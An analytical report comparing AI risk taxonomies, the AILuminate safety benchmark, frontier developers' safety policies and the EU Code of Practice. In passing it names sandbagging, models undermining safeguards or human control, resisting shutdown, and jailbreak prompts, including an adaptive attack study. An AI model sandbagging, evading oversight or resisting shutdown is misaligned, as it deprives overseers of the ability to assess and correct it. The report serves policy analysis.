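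Uuk and colleagues mention a narrower 2023 taxonomy by Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers only catastrophes. It has four headings: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. AI races are thus a quarter of the list, whereas competitive dynamics is one of the Repository's 24 subdomains. A narrow taxonomy can therefore give a structural cause a larger share than a broad one does. The 2023 taxonomy includes harms such as disinformation and inequality mainly as routes to catastrophe, so a user concerned with those harms in themselves would need another list.

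### How people fill in the forms

Researchers fill out some checklists about their own work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires one with every paper. The first question is whether the paper's claims match its contributions. Questions about reproducibility follow, and effects on society come much later. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's existential-risk analysis sheet (2022), the first questions are about how the work would reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and a later one is about whether it would also advance AI's general capabilities. The sheet could reveal that a safety paper's main effect is to make models stronger, but it would be little help with a biased hiring tool.

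A form can only prevent omissions if people fill it in, and many developers don't. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. Developers publish these documents to describe a model and its limits. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022. About 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because developers had left in the template's placeholder text. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described at least one risk. Many developers had copied their text from other cards, and only 2,672 cards had distinct risk content.

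Rao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract and classify the risks, and checked samples by hand. They built a catalogue of 2,863 risks from the distinct cards. Some are very specific, such as "biases toward anime female characters", and others are too vague to act on, such as "makes mistakes".

They then compared three sources: everything developers had mentioned, including copies; 967 entries from an early version of the Repository; and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. The shares by domain were as follows, with two domains combined in the first row:

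| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias and toxicity; system failures** | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| **Malicious use** | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| **Misinformation** | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| **Privacy and security** | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| **Socioeconomic and environmental harm** | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| **Overreliance and loss of agency** | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. For developers and malicious use, the gap is large enough to make the conclusion convincing.

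The case against researchers is weaker. Rao and colleagues defend the researchers' extra attention to socioeconomic harm and overreliance as forward-looking, since slow harms take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news. But because shares add up to 100%, extra attention to some domains lowers the share of the rest. Without the last three rows of the table, malicious use makes up about 27% of researchers' entries and 26% of incidents, and the gap disappears. Misinformation still shows a gap, at about 10% of entries and 15% of incidents.

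Incident shares are also a poor guide to severity, because a fake video and a fatal crash each count as one incident. But unlike a list of hypothetical risks, they do show that a problem is real.

Developers wrote almost nothing about socioeconomic harm in model cards, while 76% of the frameworks in the Repository preprint mention socioeconomic or environmental harm. So diffuse harms are much more clearly neglected in model cards than in academic lists. Someone documenting one model may rarely see its effects on a whole labour market, and if so, a longer form would not help much.

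The choice of taxonomy also changed the results. Under the Repository's seven domains, discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the risks in the developers' catalogue. Rao and colleagues then sorted the same catalogue with a later version of DeepMind's taxonomy, which has no category for failures specific to a model. They put risks that fitted nowhere else into the category for representation and toxicity, which ended up with over 62% of the catalogue.

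### One grade for twelve hazards

A benchmark turns a checklist into a number. AILuminate is a chatbot safety test from MLCommons, an independent organisation that develops AI benchmarks. It covers twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation and intellectual property. The official English test has 1,000 prompts for each category. A group of AI models judges whether each response breaks the rules, and the overall grade depends on the percentage of responses that do.

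Most grades compare this percentage with that of a reference system, which MLCommons bases on the two small open models that do best on the test:

| Grade | Rate of violations |
|---|---|
| **Excellent** | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference system does |
| **Very Good** | Less than half the reference rate |
| **Good** | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| **Fair** | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
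| **Poor** | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The benchmark introduced in *AILuminate* (2025) counts every violation equally. Under its rules, violations include both helping someone make nerve gas and correctly telling someone when and where to vote without adding a disclaimer.

Suppose a model responds safely to 99% of prompts in eleven categories but only 40% in the twelfth. Its overall score is (11 × 99 + 40) / 12, or about 94%. A model that is 94% safe in every category would get the same score. If the reference system were 95% safe, both models would be graded "Good".

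With twelve equal categories, the violation rate in the worst category can be up to twelve times the overall rate. A system with an overall rate of 6% could therefore have a rate of 72% in one category. At the 0.1% limit for "Excellent", no category can exceed 1.2%, so a strict enough average does protect against a high rate in any one category. But that limit was set well beyond what any system had achieved when the benchmark was introduced.

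Averages have hidden differences in real tests too. In joint tests of AI agents in several languages, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), safeguards were marginally stronger in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%. But in the breakdowns by model, scenario and type of risk, English sometimes had no clear advantage and sometimes did worse.

MLCommons also publishes a separate grade for each hazard, which would show the uneven model's weakness. If the reference system were also 95% safe in the weak category, the model's violation rate there would be twelve times the reference system's, which is a "Poor". But the top-level grade is meant for nontechnical people deciding whether to release, buy or permit a system, and they are probably the least likely to read further. The hazard grades are also relative, so if the small open models do badly on weapons, another model can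 do almost as badly and still get a "Good".

### Other ways to combine the scores

One alternative to averaging is to score a model by its worst category. Another is to give each category a weight according to its severity. If s₁ to s₁₂ are the category scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are weights that add up to 1, the weighted score is:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₂s₁₂

Suppose weapons get half the total weight and the other eleven categories share the rest equally. Three hypothetical models would then score as follows:

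| Model | Average | Worst category | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40% safe on weapons, 99% elsewhere** | 94% | 40% | 70% |
| **40% safe on specialised advice, 99% elsewhere** | 94% | 40% | 96% |
| **94% safe in every category** | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The worst-category score exposes both uneven models, but it treats missing disclaimers, which fall under "specialised advice", as seriously as help with nerve gas. It also ignores every category but the worst, so a model that was 40% safe in all of them would get the same score. Splitting categories can also lower the score, because smaller groups of prompts give noisier results and one of them is more likely to come out badly by chance.

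The weighted score distinguishes the two uneven models, but someone has to justify giving weapons half the weight, which brings back the problems of putting unlike harms on one scale. A model could also still raise its overall score by improving on defamation and copyright while remaining 40% safe on weapons. A separate minimum for weapons would prevent this trade-off. Someone would have to choose the minimum, but no one would have to decide how many defamation failures equal one weapons failure.

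A less demanding option is to keep the scores separate. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on different sheets for current harms and existential safety. Readers can then see a company's record on each, even if an overall grade hides the difference.

None of these methods can correct for attackers whom the test leaves out. The AILuminate prompts imitate naive users and people with a basic understanding of AI safety, but not experts. In an exploratory study supported by MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval automatically adapted prompts to the model under attack, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Casual users can do plenty of harm with defamation or scams, but skilled and persistent attackers probably matter more for weapons. The test is therefore likely to overstate safety most for weapons, where a failure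 could do the most harm.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a page of results from the French test, warns that a good result does not mean a model is safe. It also lists three systems that are missing because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

### Leaving the ranking to the user

Defenders of unweighted lists usually argue that they help people avoid forgetting things. On average, the frameworks Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a company that relied on any one of them would probably miss many risks. A ranking can lead readers to miss even more if they stop after the first few items.

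The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the Repository, separates listing risks from ranking them. Its guide for AI assistants directs questions about which risks exist to the Repository and questions about which matter most to the expert survey. Uuk and colleagues leave policymakers to set priorities, and NIST, the US standards agency, leaves users to rank the items on its list.

There are good reasons for this, since the same harm can matter more in one setting than in another. Kennedy and Vargas Campos make this argument about schools in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (2024). Schools watch their students more closely than most institutions watch adults, and they share sensitive information with parents, but they also need to let students make mistakes in private. A fixed weight for privacy chosen for the general public could easily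 be wrong in a school. Kennedy and Vargas Campos see general taxonomies as essential starting points that communities should adapt.

Leaving each sector to rank its own risks also has a weakness, because some of the sectors where AI could do the most harm, including education, have little money and few trained staff. A school without anyone to rank the risks may treat them all alike, or accept the ranking of the company selling it the software.

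The defence is also weaker for pooled grades than for lists. The Repository lists items without a total, so users can choose their own weights. A single grade already includes weights, and giving each category 1,000 prompts is a decision about how much each one matters. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* advises people not to rely on the benchmark alone and to do their own checks. That is sensible advice, but people with the time and skill to follow it have less need for a single grade.

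## Entry tests in company safety policies

Leading AI developers mostly avoid putting different kinds of harm on one scale. Their safety policies, published rules for severe risks from their most capable models, cover a few risks and leave the others to separate documents. Each covered risk has at least one capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. Developers apply each threshold separately, so never defaming anyone does not improve a model's assessment for biological weapons, even though it would raise a pooled grade.

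This removes the averaging problem but moves much of the argument over priorities to an earlier step, the entry test that determines which risks get a threshold. Every policy has such a test, even if it is not explicit. A harm that narrowly fails the test has no release condition and no lower score to show how close it came.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an unusually explicit entry test. OpenAI tracks a capability, meaning that it tests for it and prepares safeguards, if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

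- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from advanced AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches OpenAI's bar for severe harm.
- Net new: without advanced AI, nobody could produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools from about 2021.
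- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which in 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's criteria were similar to OpenAI's but did not include measurability.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. In effect, OpenAI accepts the worry that frequent harms crowd out attention to catastrophes, and set its threshold to prevent that.

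If a few thousand deaths count about as much as a few hundred billion dollars under OpenAI's bar, one death is equivalent to roughly $100 million. That is 10,000 times the dollar value per death implied by the top of the "severe" level in Saeri and colleagues' survey. A disaster that killed 5,000 people would easily pass OpenAI's bar but fall well short of the survey's "catastrophic" level.

A risk must meet all five criteria, so it can be likely to meet each one and still be more likely to fail the test than to pass it. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a risk meets each criterion, and that the five judgements are independent. The chance that it meets them all is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. OpenAI doesn't use probabilities here, and the criteria surely overlap, so this figure is only illustrative.

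Three areas pass OpenAI's entry test: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger, such as helping an expert to develop a novel pathogen, and needs safeguards even during development. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

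Self-improvement is the category in OpenAI's policy closest to a structural risk. It reaches "Critical" if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI worries that new dangers would then appear faster than its oversight could find them. But the policy treats self-improvement as a measurable ability of OpenAI's own models and leaves out the competition that might push several companies to the same point.

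### A weapon, a campaign and a labour market

OpenAI hasn't published a verdict on each criterion for the risks it leaves out. Its wording suggests roughly these results for three cases:

| Criterion | Biological weapon | Mass persuasion | Gradual job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| **Measurable** | Passes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| **Severe** | Passes | Doubtful | Probably passes |
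| **Net new** | Passes | Doubtful | Probably passes |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable** | Passes | Probably fails | Fails |

In the first case, a novice uses a model to make and release a known pathogen. OpenAI can test for this by checking how well a model helps at each of five stages, from the initial idea to release, including questions about failed laboratory work. States have been able to make such weapons for decades, so the risk is "net new" only because the criterion depends on who the attacker is.

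In the second case, a government might use chatbots to hold millions of tailored conversations before an election. Researchers can measure in an experiment whether a model changes people's minds, but whether severe harm follows also depends on how many people the campaign reaches, what else they hear and what they do afterwards. Propaganda is old, though nobody in 2021 could have afforded a separate conversation with every voter. Attributing thousands of deaths to the campaign would be very hard. Opponents would usually have time to respond, although a stolen election may be difficult to undo. Persuasion is therefore weak on four criteria, but it doesn't clearly fail any of them.

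If job losses cost a million workers $50,000 each per year for four years, the total would be $200 billion, which meets the financial bar. Employers and customers might gain as much as the workers lost, however, and the framework doesn't specify whether gains offset damage. Whatever the total, the case fails the last criterion because the harm is gradual and feasible remedies exist, including retraining and unemployment insurance. These remedies count even if no government is likely to pay for them.

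The last criterion therefore excludes most diffuse harms because they happen slowly. A loss of $200 billion in one afternoon can meet it, but the same loss over four years meets it only if nobody can remedy the damage. A decent argument for this is that blocking a release is most useful when there will be no time to react afterwards, whereas people can notice a slow harm and adjust. The argument is weaker for harms that are hard to detect early, or hard to reverse once firms and schools have reorganised around a technology.

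Whether a risk counts as "net new" also depends on how broadly someone describes it, as with the experts' 10% threshold for catastrophe. "Job loss" sounds old because automation has displaced workers for centuries. But 2021 tools might not have been able to cause "the loss of most translation jobs within five years," so that risk could count as new.

The test can also exclude tail risks. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which it studies but doesn't formally track. It moved them because building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and classified knowledge, and because it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting, not because the harm wasn't severe enough. Other research categories include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, both of which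 matter a great deal for misalignment.

These categories have consequences. For instance, a model with High capability in any tracked area needs a report on safeguards against misalignment. But the measurability criterion sorts risks partly by how good their tests are, and the least understood risks may have the worst tests.

### Why persuasion came out

Persuasion was one of the four areas OpenAI tracked in its original 2023 framework. Under those rules, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower in every area. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025, it therefore removed a condition for release.

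In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion risks to its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and to its limits on political campaigning and lobbying. It said it would also keep investigating influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI gave two reasons: many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and persuasion risks don't meet its criteria, which are limited to a specific definition of severe harm. It also mentioned its work on technical standards for tracing where digital content comes from and its support for state bills on the same subject.

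Critics thought OpenAI's decision was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and the media, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or people under authoritarian governments. A safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously found the decision reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

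Radsch is in effect objecting to the severity bar. It is terrible when a chatbot talks one teenager into self-harm, but this would have to happen thousands of times to count as severe, and even then the cases would be scattered over months or years. The anonymous researcher's point concerns measurability, which seems a better reason for exclusion than the one OpenAI emphasised.

OpenAI's first reason resembles Google DeepMind's reason for setting structural risks aside, which is that an AI developer is badly placed to deal with them. This is less convincing for persuasion, because a developer can train a model to be less manipulative and measure the result, whereas it can't run a country's unemployment insurance. OpenAI can still punish customers who run influence campaigns, but under the framework it no longer has a reason to hold back a model for being too persuasive.

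### Anthropic's shorter list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic" risks, which Anthropic describes as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic uses the word in its plain meaning, without a list of criteria or a threshold in deaths or dollars. The bar seems higher than OpenAI's, since 5,000 deaths need not destabilise anything global, but it is also vaguer. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

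The policy has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
- AI that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings, and that could carry out sabotage which makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
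- AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

Anthropic's safety policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, persuasion or economic disruption. The company leaves other harms to its Usage Policy, the rules its customers must follow, and to its research on societal impacts. A usage policy suits misuse because it can forbid customers to run scams. It is much less useful against structural harm, where each customer may be doing something acceptable. For example, an employer who buys an AI model and then hires fewer people has not broken any rule.

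The release conditions for the policy's short list are not especially strict. The 2024 version kept Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because Anthropic argues that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. Its own plan remains specific for known biological weapons, where it will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including classifiers, separate models that detect and block dangerous exchanges.

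Anthropic now makes its overall decisions mainly through a Risk Report, published every three to six months, in which it must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk but has not yet done so itself. It says it may also pause in other circumstances, but does not commit to doing so.

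In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the added transparency and preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic loosened its conditions in the rewrite while keeping a narrow scope, so a long list of risks isn't always the reason a policy is weak.

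### Google's two levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two kinds of threshold for the models Google DeepMind builds. "Critical capability levels" mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but less than severe harm. There are two of these so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google can't rule out their undermining human control.

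A lower level makes the entry test less abrupt. A model that might contribute to a smaller chemical attack would not meet a test for severe harm, but Google can still require proportionate safeguards. A company could in principle add a third level for common harms such as fraud, although each level would need its own tests and reviews.

Google includes "harmful manipulation", which it marks as exploratory, among its critical levels. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in severe harm. Google acknowledges that such manipulation would do harm more slowly than other threats and that society has defences against it. Much the same considerations count against including persuasion under OpenAI's last criterion, but Google has already included the risk when it uses them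 to decide how much security the model needs.

The reduced urgency has little visible effect on that security. Google recommends the same security level for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks, and higher levels only for models that accelerate or automate AI research. The levels come from a scale that the research institute RAND developed for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google has release conditions for both manipulation and biological weapons, so OpenAI could apparently have kept persuasion in its framework without weakening its rules on biological weapons.

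Structural risk appears in Google's policy only as one of the risks, along with misuse and misalignment, that AI systems doing AI research could increase until they became severe. Google sets no separate capability level for structural risk, and it is hard to see how it could. A capability threshold applies to one model, while the damage from a race between developers, or from mass unemployment, depends on how many organisations do similar things at once.

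Side by side, the three policies cover these risks:

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Tracked and critical levels |
| **Cyberattacks** | Two thresholds | None | Critical level |
| **Persuasion or manipulation** | Removed in 2025 | None | Exploratory critical level |
| **Automated AI research** | Two thresholds | One threshold | Two critical levels |
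| **Misalignment** | Research categories | One threshold | Tracked level |
| **Job loss and inequality** | None | None | None |

The safety policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set no threshold for competition, but all three companies take it into account when deciding how much safety is enough. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly discloses the change, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google may count a rival's poorly protected model as evidence that its own release would add little danger. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily on this kind of argument.

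### Astra crosses a threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest capability threshold, Critical, for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), an unreleased model, Astra, did well enough in tests that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability. A model at that level can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal.

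OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, isolated its testing environments and strengthened protection of its weights. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

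OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had paused certain training for two weeks, according to National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would at first give the most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, and it warned that its safeguards might block some legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI announced Astra's broad release in its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after its first public warning.

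The threshold clearly affected OpenAI's conduct and led to specific safeguards, as defenders of narrow frameworks would hope. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule exactly. The 2025 framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, but OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet controls it was still putting in place. That could be compliance, since the rule ends the halt once suitable standards exist, but it means that the company under restriction also writes the standard that lifts it. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, yet in August it was still using the 2025 definition almost word for word.

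The refusal figures also give some reason for concern. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and monitoring should catch some persistent attackers, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows why refusals can't be the only safeguard against a severe risk.

The threshold's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face hack, which had already given OpenAI a reason to contain its models better. Although Astra wasn't involved in the hack, OpenAI would probably have added some of the new controls without the threshold. The designation and the extra testing before release are easier to attribute to the framework. The framework didn't require OpenAI to ask, at any point in those weeks, whether Astra would put programmers out of work.

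### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been harder to apply. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, if the doubling plausibly comes largely from AI doing the research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, or a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

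Anthropic revised this threshold again in July 2026. Under the new wording, a steady or slowing pace of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The reasoning is that AI may only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, in which case there is less reason to expect runaway acceleration. But a company could then depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the threshold.

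Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends heavily on judgement. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its earlier research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

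Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model, while the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

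Crossing this threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic's plans for it include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical development work and outside review of its Risk Reports. The two commitments to delay apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines by the same threshold, and the conditions about competitors also hold. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a stronger constraint on paper, because it applies regardless of what rivals do, unless OpenAI invokes its exception.

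### Before training, before release and after

Release is a late point at which to discover that a model is dangerous, since a company's own staff may have been using it for months. The three policies spread their checks as follows:

| | Before or during training | Before or at release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Forecasts, then tests during development if these suggest severe risk | Tests of every covered model, and a safeguards review from the High threshold | New tests after major changes, and a review if safeguards seem to be failing |
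| **Anthropic** | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Published analysis of any significantly more capable model | Risk Report on all public models every three to six months |
| **Google** | Checks on successive versions, with alerts set below the critical levels | Full assessment before a new model's first outside release, and a safety case from the critical levels | Monitoring and incident reviews, which can change the assessment |

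A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. None of the policies makes a routine test a condition for starting a training run. This is partly unavoidable because there is no model to test before the run, but a company can forecast what the run is likely to produce and prepare its security before it starts.

The tests also differ over which uses of a model require safeguards. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for outside deployment. For misalignment and automated research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk uses by its own staff, but not for further development. This follows from the causes of harm, since a misaligned model could do damage inside the company that built it, whereas a terrorist would first need access to the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) likewise includes a review before internal deployment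 in its chapter on misalignment.

OpenAI has recently moved its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework for these practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and outside release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

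These changes affect when OpenAI checks a model, while the Preparedness Framework still determines which risks the company tracks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with new laws, and described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Exclusions and unknown risks

Entry tests are easier to defend when a company explains why it left out certain risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to about a third of the available marks, with a median of 18%. Companies often excluded risks without justifying the choice, and they generally had no systematic way to look for risks that nobody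 had yet identified.

The percentages are pooled grades, so a company that scores 30% isn't necessarily half as dangerous as one that scores 15%. The study also came out before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and the latest version of Google's. But its two findings about scope don't depend on the overall score, and they still apply in part.

OpenAI explained in one paragraph why it removed persuasion, and outsiders can use its published criteria to work out why other harms might not qualify. Anthropic and Google point to other policies and research that deal with harms outside the scope of their safety policies. None of the three gives a specific reason for leaving out job losses, so a reader can't tell whether the company considers them too small, too slow or someone else's responsibility.

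Unknown risks are a deeper problem for this kind of policy. OpenAI's first criterion requires a causal path that someone can describe, and its second requires a test, so a danger that nobody has imagined can't meet either. Google keeps looking for further areas of severe risk as part of its research, and Anthropic has to state in each Risk Report how it chose the threats it assessed, which lets outside reviewers challenge the choice. Companies could also pay people to explore a new model without a list of expected dangers, and monitor how customers use it after release. The search has to be broad even if the policy is narrow, because a company can't apply an entry test to a risk that nobody has found.

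## Laws that set a short list of severe risks apart

A company can remove a risk from its own safety policy, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Legislators in the European Union and three US states have now written lists of severe risks, which companies can't edit. These lists are also short, and they largely overlap on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They differ in how large a harm must be to count, whether it must happen all at once, and what companies must do about unlisted harms.

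### Four compulsory risks in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in EU law means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this class. Companies must assess and reduce these risks, and one way to show that they do is to sign a Code of Practice. The part of the Code that covers such models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

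- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk: the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

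For each of these, a signatory writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the tier the model has reached. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. Each company draws up its own tiers, but it may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until the risk is acceptable.

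Other risks go through a separate procedure. A signatory lists candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, the environment, public mental health, economic security and concentration of power. It then decides which candidates are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility also count towards calling a risk systemic but aren't required. A slow harm can therefore qualify, which is very difficult under OpenAI's entry test.

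Once a signatory calls a risk systemic, almost all the same duties apply, including the release condition. The main exception is that the signatory may use other criteria if capability tiers don't suit the risk. So discrimination could in principle delay a model's release in Europe, but only if the company releasing it has decided that discrimination is a systemic risk. The company has reasons not to decide this, because every extra risk requires more scenarios and tests, and the Code gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate time for most evaluations.

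### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, with comments from hundreds of people in industry, academia and civil society. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had five compulsory risks. Four were earlier versions of the current ones. The fifth was large-scale illegal discrimination, for instance when many organisations use the same biased model to make important decisions about people.

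The drafters published the considerations they used to choose these risks. They asked how quickly a harm develops, whether anyone can reverse it, whether major international frameworks recognise it, and whether a developer can assess it. OpenAI uses similar criteria, but a risk has to meet all of them to enter its policy. The drafters weighed theirs together, so a slow but well-documented harm could still be included.

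Discrimination didn't stay in for long. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out in March, and in it the drafters moved discrimination to an optional list, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported. The list changed as follows:

| Risk | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation** | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
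| **Discrimination** | Compulsory | Optional | Candidate |
| **Privacy** | To consider | Optional | Candidate |
| **Child sexual abuse material** | To consider | Optional | Candidate |
| **Environment** | To consider | Left out | Candidate |

A "candidate" is a risk that signatories must draw on when they compile their list, but may then decide is not systemic.

Campaigners objected in a joint letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the third draft had moved fundamental rights and child sexual abuse to an appendix of voluntary measures. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act also wrote to the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they were alarmed that assessing various risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". That description fits discrimination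 well, but the change was smaller for privacy and abuse material, which the second draft had only required companies to consider.

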